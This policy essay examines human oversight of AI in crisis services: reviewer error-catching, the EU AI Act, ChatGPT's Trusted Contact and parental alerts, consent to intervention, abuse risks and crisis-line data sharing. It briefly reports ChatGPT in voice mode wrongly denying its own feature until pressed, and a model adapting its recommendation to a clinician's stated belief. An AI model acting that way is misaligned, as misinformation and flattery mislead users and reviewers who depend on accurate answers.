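A law that relies on people to catch an algorithm's errors may protect nobody if people often miss them. Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He surveyed about 40 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms in ways that people mostly can't. In his view, such rules also legitimize flawed tools, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the tool. He wants an agency, before it uses a tool, to show that the tool is suitable and that its form of oversight works, and to get public approval.

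According to Hindi (2025), in *Green*, Green has also said that overseers often have many cases and little time. This makes their position unfair as well as ineffective. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame after an accident falls on the nearest human, even one who had little control over the machine. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the machine and its maker. A police officer who accepts a low risk rating after a hurried interview is in this position, since the officer's name is on the decision.

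Article 14 of the EU AI Act is a good test of both arguments, but it does not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved its start date to December 2, 2027 for the uses on the Act's high-risk list, which include sorting emergency calls, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

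Green's first objection applies fairly strongly to Article 14, which requires overseers to stay alert to automation bias but sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. The physicians with 20 hours of AI training presumably knew about automation bias, but planted errors still misled them. A provider could formally meet every requirement even if its reviewers made the results worse.

His charge of legitimizing flawed tools fits the Act less well, because the Act also regulates the system itself, with requirements on accuracy, data quality and risk management. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a person does not take a system off the high-risk list. The charge fits better where human involvement removes a legal restriction. For example, EU data protection law limits decisions based solely on automated processing, which gives an agency a reason to add a reviewer whether or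 not the reviewer catches errors.

By Elish's argument, Article 14 could help or harm the person overseeing the system. The power to halt a system gives a counselor real control if there is time to use it, but otherwise it becomes evidence that the counselor could have prevented the harm. An employer that wants to hold reviewers responsible should therefore have to show how long they had for each case and what information they could see.

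### What helps reviewers catch errors

The most studied remedy is to have people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* found that people's accuracy at matching faces fell steeply when the AI was wrong, and cites preliminary evidence that deciding first reduces this overreliance. The remedy is only partial, since all of the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA disagreed and was wrong.

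Deciding first also takes effort. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of clinical imaging, participants who had to judge before seeing the AI's answer seemed less willing to use the AI in their daily work, though the difference could have been due to chance. A crisis service could reserve the practice for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to send the police. It should also hide the person's first judgment from the AI, because a model may adapt its answer to what the clinician already believes, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) suggests.

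A service can measure how reliably its reviewers catch AI errors by mixing in test cases, some of which contain a wrong AI output. The trials with planted errors show that this method can reveal failures that are not visible in an average score. Fifty planted errors would give a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 40, the true catch rate would probably be between 67 and 89 percent. The cases should come from old or fictional conversations and run outside the live queue, so no caller waits behind a test.

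The case for limiting workload rests partly on breast screening. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women that Sánchez reviews, radiologists supported by AI had 44 percent less reading to do than under the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan, and they found more cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0). The trial shows that a service can cut the amount people check without missing more, if the AI is good at choosing what they check. It doesn't show how many cases one person can safely review. A crisis service would have to learn that by seeding its own test cases at different times of a shift.

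To check how reliably staff correct the AI, a service should record the AI's output, the person's first judgment, the final decision and, where possible, what happened afterward in each case. It can then calculate how many of the AI's errors staff correct and how many of its right answers they overturn. Allegheny County's records allowed outside researchers to do something similar when the tool displayed faulty scores. If a service logs overrides without outcomes, it can see only how often staff disagree with the AI, and a manager might press those who disagree most to stop, even if they were the ones catching its mistakes.

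## User control, consent and alerts to other people

Even a well-supervised service can do something that the person seeking help never wanted. That person could hold at least five decisions:

- Whether to talk to an AI or a person.
- Whom else the service contacts, such as a friend, a parent or the police.
- What the service tells them about the conversation.
- When to stop, which includes withdrawing permission given earlier.
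- What the service keeps afterward, and who may use it.

New Zealand's Welcome service gives people some say in the first decision by letting them ignore the AI and wait for a counselor. About half of the respondents in an Australian survey said they would be less likely to use a crisis service if they knew it relied on automated technology (Neville, 2025, *When Help Isn't Fully Human*). When a service hides its use of AI, people can't make that choice for themselves.

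Decisions about contacting someone else are harder, because users may be least able to make them during a crisis, when they matter most. A service can ask in advance, while the user is calm, but circumstances change. For example, a partner the user chose as a contact may later be the cause of the crisis.

### How Trusted Contact works

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature asks adults to choose in advance. It works as follows, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and the company's help page, *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*:

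1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation, which includes the user's name and email address.
2. The person has a week to accept. If they decline or don't answer, the user can choose someone else.
3. Software flags a conversation in which the user may be talking about suicide in a way that suggests serious danger.
4. ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact. It also suggests ways for the user to start that conversation themselves.
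5. Trained reviewers assess the conversation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers are seriously concerned, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app.

The message says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be concerning and encourages the contact to check in. It includes no part of the conversation. Either person can end the arrangement at any time.

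The warning in step 4 is the best part of the design because it gives the user a chance to call the contact first, which may be easier than explaining an alert from a software company. OpenAI says that without this warning, no reviewer will see the conversation and no alert will go out. But some users may stop typing when they see the warning, and OpenAI has published nothing on how often that happens. Its description of the feature also doesn't cover whether removing the contact at this point stops an alert that is already under review.

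Leaving the conversation out of the alert protects only some of the user's privacy, since the alert still reveals that they have been talking about suicide. It also gives the contact little to act on. A friend who gets the message at work can't tell whether the user described a plan for that night or a feeling they have had for years. OpenAI could let users write part of the alert in advance, for example to ask for a phone call instead of a visit or to tell the friend which medication is in the house.

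Users also need to know what they are agreeing to. OpenAI's May 2026 announcement described alerts about self-harm, but an August copy of the help page refers only to suicide. A user who injures themselves without wanting to die can't be sure whether that would trigger an alert. Users who enroll also accept that a reviewer may read a very private conversation, which some people will mind more than the alert itself.

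An hour is a long time to wait if someone has already taken an overdose, and the contact may be asleep when the message arrives. OpenAI says the feature is not an emergency service and tells users not to rely on it alone.

### A setting that few people see

A feature that users must set up before a crisis helps only those who find it in time. When NPR looked for ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature in September 2026, its reporter, her editor and several other users had never been told about it. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told either. When they asked ChatGPT about it in voice mode, it suggested that they were thinking of another app, and it acknowledged the feature only after the reporter insisted.

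Trusted Contact doesn't work in voice mode, though OpenAI told NPR it was working on this. The company said ChatGPT "may" suggest the feature when someone types messages that show suicidal thoughts and serious distress. By then, it is late to start looking for a contact, who has up to a week to accept.

OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no numbers. Adoption limits the feature's reach because alerts can go out only for users who have a contact in place. An estimated 1,500 of every million weekly users show signs of suicidal planning. If 5 percent of those 1,500 had one, alerts could go out for at most 75, even if the software and the reviewers never missed a case.

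The suicide prevention experts NPR consulted saw some value in the feature. Holly Wilcox of Johns Hopkins University said that OpenAI should ideally offer it to all users before any emergency. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention nonprofit, found the steps simple, though she thought they might be harder to follow for someone who is very upset. In focus groups held by her organization, people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt wanted to be able to choose a contact while they were thinking clearly.

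Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, pointed out that people who are seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden to others, so they may be the least willing to nominate anyone. A therapist can work through that belief with a client and help choose a suitable person. Lockman doubts a chatbot can do this. She still considers the feature another opportunity for human support, but wants to see research before she believes it saves lives.

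Letting users name a contact on the sign-up screen, with an equally visible option to decline, would be a simple improvement. Services would be asking people before they felt like a burden, though some would name a contact without much thought. An annual reminder to check the choice would help.

### Alerts to parents

Teenagers have less control over alerts than adults do. OpenAI introduced parental alerts in September 2025, and Meta did the same for its chatbot, Meta AI, in July 2026. The table compares both types of parental alert with Trusted Contact, based on OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* and Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026).

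| | Trusted Contact | ChatGPT parental alerts | Meta AI parental alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert | One adult the user chooses | A linked parent or guardian | A parent who uses Instagram's supervision tools |
| What triggers it | Serious concern about suicide | Serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, or an account closed over violence | Signs that the teenager may be at risk of suicide or self-harm |
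| Human review | Yes | Yes for self-harm and disordered eating | Yes, while Meta improves its detection |

On ChatGPT, a teenager and a parent must both agree to link their accounts. Alerts to the parent are then on by default. Like alerts to a trusted contact, they don't include the conversation. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but ChatGPT notifies the parent. OpenAI doesn't describe any warning to the teenager before an alert is sent, so the teenager may learn of the alert from a worried or angry parent.

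Both companies accept some false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says the company would rather alert a parent than stay silent. Meta says it will alert the parent if the teenager's intent is ambiguous. This is reasonable if a false alarm usually leads to no more than an awkward conversation. In some families the result would be much worse, and neither the software nor the reviewers can easily tell which families those are.

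Alerts may also change what teenagers write. A teenager who knows that a parent may hear about a conversation could say less, or open an account with a false age. Nobody has published a study of how often this happens.

Some critics object to relying on parents at all. Meta already alerted parents whose teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for terms related to suicide. When it announced those alerts, the children's advocate Josh Golin told Fortune (2026) that the company was "shifting the burden to parents" instead of fixing its products. He added that children whose parents don't use the supervision tools deserve protection too. His objections are a good argument against making alerts the main safeguard, but they don't show that alerts leave the families who use them worse off.

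### A test in which no alert came

Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026) examined whether ChatGPT's parental alerts arrive. Testers created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers and linked each one to a parent's account. They then played one of four characters in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert, although every conversation contained explicit statements about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, and one character asked for a plan to end her life.

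Alerts did arrive for two accounts that testers had used for weeks:

| | Before the August 2026 update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 990 | 450 |
| Messages that psychiatrists said called for crisis resources | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| When they arrived | Three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure | Within the hour of testing on that topic |

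There were only four alerts for 792 serious messages, but a parent doesn't need hundreds of alerts about the same child. The three-day delay and the lack of a time stamp are more worrying, because a parent can't tell whether the conversation took place that evening or earlier in the week.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts seem to depend more on a history of troubling conversations than on how serious a single one is. OpenAI's explanation is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out, and that most of the testing may have finished before then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). OpenAI also said that a technical issue may have delayed some messages, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*.

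Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours. It doesn't say how many, so we don't know how many failures OpenAI's explanation leaves unaccounted for. To distinguish between the two explanations, testers would need accounts that had been linked for weeks and used only for homework before a teenager first disclosed a crisis on them.

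OpenAI updated its help page about the linking delay only after it reviewed the findings. Before then, a parent who linked accounts because they were worried that evening would not have known the alerts weren't working yet.

Some mental health apps designed for teenagers respond faster. In Common Sense Media's tests, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. The companies behind those apps expect such conversations and have far fewer users than ChatGPT, but the result shows that a company can organize a quick response.

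Common Sense Media has an interest in these rules because it sponsored Adam's Law, a California law on crisis referrals, parental alerts and age checks that takes effect in July 2027. OpenAI endorsed the law, and the OpenAI foundation partly funds the Common Sense Media institute that ran the tests. These ties could bias the tests for or against OpenAI, with no obvious overall direction. OpenAI's records would be more useful evidence. As Common Sense Media noted when the teen version launched, the public doesn't know how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take or how often the system misses a case.

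### What people at risk say they want

Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults who had recent mental health problems and had used AI for emotional support. About half had experienced suicidal thoughts in the past year, and 71 percent were in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

Most of these people could get some care, but 62 percent used AI partly because they didn't want to burden or worry another person. This supports Lockman's doubts about who will sign up for Trusted Contact. Another 21.3 percent said they were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One, who cared for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, feared being admitted to a hospital and leaving him with nobody to look after him.

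The participants also ranked six ways a chatbot could respond to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Acknowledging the person and then showing crisis resources ranked first overall. Participants disagreed about immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8 percent ranked first and 24.8 percent ranked last. Random ranking would have put it in each position about 17 percent of the time.

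Varadarajan and colleagues scored people's preferences from −3 to +3. A positive score means someone prefers crisis resources or a handoff, and a negative score means they prefer the chatbot to keep talking and adapt to them. The average was +1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those with such thoughts, and +0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk.

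On average, the people at highest risk therefore favored the two approaches about equally, though they wanted escalation less than others did. The score combines hotline information with immediate human contact, so it can't show whether they liked the information or the contact less.

These preferences are about an imagined conversation and don't show what would keep anyone safe. Someone might hate an interruption that saved their life. But preferences affect safety, because a user who expects an unwanted handoff may close the chat or say less next time. A chatbot could ask what makes talking to a person difficult before suggesting it. The caregiver might accept a phone call after learning that it wouldn't automatically lead to a hospital visit.

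One result gives some support to the idea behind Trusted Contact. People whose chatbot had suggested turning to a friend, relative or peer had about twice the odds of reporting that they had contacted someone they trusted. However, chatbots may have made this suggestion more often to people who had mentioned having friends, which could help explain the link. Suggestions of professional help showed no such link, although nearly everyone who received one approved of it.

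### Sending help without consent

In an involuntary intervention, the person has no say in who is contacted. The 988 network asks its counselors to try the least invasive option first. They send emergency services without consent as a last resort, when they believe someone is at imminent risk and can't or won't take steps to stay safe.

The network has said that fewer than 2 percent of contacts lead to an emergency dispatch, including those the caller agrees to. Two percent of the 11 million contacts the government expects in fiscal 2027 would be 220,000.

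Counselors send emergency services without the caller's cooperation much more often when callers are in the greatest danger. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016) studied counselors' reports on 491 calls to 988's predecessor from people at imminent risk. Counselors got the caller's cooperation in staying safe in about three-quarters of these calls, and sent emergency services without it in about a quarter. Because the study relied on counselors' reports, it can't show how the callers saw the same events or whether the danger was as great as the counselors thought.

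The case for intervening is that suicidal crises often pass, and most people who survive an attempt do not later die by suicide. Someone who has taken an overdose may also lose consciousness before they can change their mind. In the lithium overdose that Crisis Text Line describes, waiting for consent could have been fatal.

Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by transgender people, will not send police or other emergency services without the caller's consent. It argues that a police visit can endanger a transgender caller, and that forced hospital care can be traumatic. People who fear either may never call, or may hide how serious their thoughts are. They may therefore be more open about danger with a line that promises not to intervene without their consent.

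Neither side has strong evidence about how many lives each policy saves, which is the main question. A randomized trial would be very hard to justify, and no helpline can count the people who stayed away because of its policy.

The evidence is better on what may follow an intervention. Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy (*A Danger to Self and Others*, 2025) studied involuntary hospitalization in Allegheny County. Chance largely determined which doctor evaluated a patient, and some doctors hospitalized far more people than others. Among patients whom some doctors would have hospitalized and others would not, hospitalization more than doubled the chance of death by suicide or overdose over the next three months.

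This weakens the common assumption that, when in doubt, forcing help on someone is the safe choice. But it doesn't show that hospitalization harms people whom every doctor would admit, and a police visit doesn't always lead to hospitalization.

The case for overriding consent is strongest when a suicide attempt is already under way and the person can no longer take part in the decision. When someone describes a plan but is still talking, it is usually better to continue the conversation. A service should state its policy on overriding consent before the conversation begins, so that people who fear the police can choose another line.

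Technology companies are adopting similar powers. Meta says it is building the ability to contact emergency services when a conversation with Meta AI suggests an imminent risk of suicide, for adults as well as teenagers. It already made more than 19,000 such referrals in 2025 over posts on Facebook and Instagram. That figure doesn't show how many of these people were in danger or what happened after the referrals.

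OpenAI had not been referring self-harm cases to the police. In September 2025, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services about a teenager, for example if there was an imminent threat to life and it couldn't reach a parent.

People who call 988 know they have contacted a crisis service, but someone who opens a chatbot to complain about a bad day may not know that the conversation could lead the company to call the police. The company also has no trained counselor in the chat to ask what the person meant. Companies that are prepared to call the police should let users name someone to contact first. Trusted Contact already collects that name, but only from users who find the setting.

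### When the alert reaches an abuser

An alert can endanger someone who lives with an abuser. Common Sense Media's test included a character named Amara, a 14-year-old who lives with an abusive father. The tester playing her told ChatGPT that her father would kill her if it contacted him. No alert arrived, which counted as a failure in the test. But if the system had worked as designed and the father had held the linked account, it would have alerted him that his daughter was discussing suicide.

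Amara could unlink the accounts, but ChatGPT would notify her father of that too. Each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so she couldn't add an aunt as a second person to alert. A reviewer who reads such a conversation should be able to withhold the alert and direct her to a child protection service or another adult. OpenAI says its reviewers evaluate the danger to the teenager, but doesn't describe how they decide whether the parent is safe to contact.

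Adults can face a similar problem if a controlling partner insists on being the trusted contact and would notice if the user removed them. Before saving a contact, ChatGPT could ask in private whether the user feels safe with that person, though the question is itself a risk if the partner is watching the screen.

An abuser can often read their partner's conversations with a chatbot without receiving an alert. Many know their partner's passcode, share a computer with them or have put monitoring software on their device. A chatbot also stores conversations in the user's account, so anyone who uses a laptop signed in to that account may be able to read what the user wrote on a phone.

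Many websites for survivors have an exit button that quickly replaces the page with something harmless, such as a weather forecast. This helps when someone walks into the room, but it usually doesn't clear the browser's history, and it can't defeat monitoring software. New Zealand's Women's Refuge offers a tool called the Shielded Site, which opens from a button on ordinary business websites and leaves no trace in the browser's history.

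Deleting a conversation can help too, but a suddenly empty history may make an abuser suspicious, and the survivor may later want the record as evidence in court. A chatbot for survivors could let them choose at the start whether to keep anything, and explain how to save a copy somewhere the abuser can't reach. It should also warn them that deleting a conversation from the screen may not immediately remove it from the company's servers.

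Contact details need the same care. The Welcome service that Women's Refuge planned to use on its web chat asks people how to reach them. A follow-up call or text after a dropped conversation could reveal that they had sought help. The service should ask when it is safe to call, whether it may leave a message and what name the caller should use.

Research on chatbots for survivors of domestic abuse gives more guidance on design than evidence of safety. For *Designing Chatbots to Support Victims and Survivors of Domestic Abuse* (2024), Saglam, Nurse and Sugiura interviewed professionals from support services and the police, and examined support websites. They recommended how such chatbots should work, but did not measure whether survivors who used one were safer. A trial would have to count the benefits and any harm that results when an abuser finds out a survivor is using the chatbot. Follow-up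 phone calls from researchers could cause the same harm by alerting the abuser.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris

Control over what a service keeps can matter long after a conversation ends. In January 2022, Politico revealed that Crisis Text Line had shared conversation data with Loris, a for-profit company started by Crisis Text Line's founder, Nancy Lublin. Loris used the data to develop customer service software. Crisis Text Line removed identifying details before sharing the data and did not sell it, but expected a share of Loris's profits.

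Crisis Text Line needed a stable source of income, and Neville describes the arrangement as a way to fund free crisis support through commercial software. Crisis Text Line could also cite its terms of service, which told texters that it might share data.

A person who is thinking of suicide is in no state to study terms of service, and few people would guess that their messages might help a company handle customer complaints. Removing names doesn't make up for the lack of informed consent, because a story about a particular school or accident can still identify the person who tells it, and even people who can't be identified may object to this use of their words.

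The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American watchdog group, condemned Crisis Text Line's data sharing with Loris as a violation of trust. Within days, Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement and asked Loris to delete the data. A texter who objected could not have brought this about alone, and deleting the data would not necessarily undo its effect on software already trained on it.

Crisis services have good reasons to use old conversations. Crisis Text Line's triage model and the tool that showed Dutch counselors examples of earlier replies were both trained on them. A service could ask for permission after the conversation, when the person is calmer, and ask separately about training its own tools, academic research and commercial use. Many people would never answer, and the service would have to treat silence as a refusal, at least for commercial use. It would lose data and perhaps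 income, but it could promise texters that nobody profits from their messages without their agreement.

Individual counselors can break such a promise without the service deciding to do so. Neville interviewed volunteers at Crisis Text Line and found that some used ChatGPT on their own initiative to proofread messages or look up advice. One pasted parts of real conversations into it to get suggestions for a reply. The texters had not agreed to this, and Crisis Text Line could no longer control what happened to their messages.

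### Conversations after a death

The opposite problem arises when a company withholds conversations that might help others. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 and left hundreds of pages of conversations with ChatGPT. Complex's *Sam Altman Blasted by Grieving Mother Over ChatGPT's Role* reports that she had told it about increasingly serious suicidal thoughts while hiding much of her distress from her family, friends and therapist. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, wants OpenAI to give researchers access to the conversations of users who have died. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has refused to release them without the users' consent.

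Reiley calls the privacy argument "a little rich" coming from an industry that relies on personal information. Researchers need real conversations because most tests of chatbots use invented ones. But Sophie's case shows why some users would refuse to share theirs. She had told ChatGPT what she was keeping from the people closest to her.

OpenAI could ask users, while they are alive, who may read their conversations after they die, much as many countries ask people whether they want to donate their organs. A user could allow approved researchers to read them but not relatives, or allow neither. The question could appear beside Trusted Contact in the settings, though only people who look there would see it.
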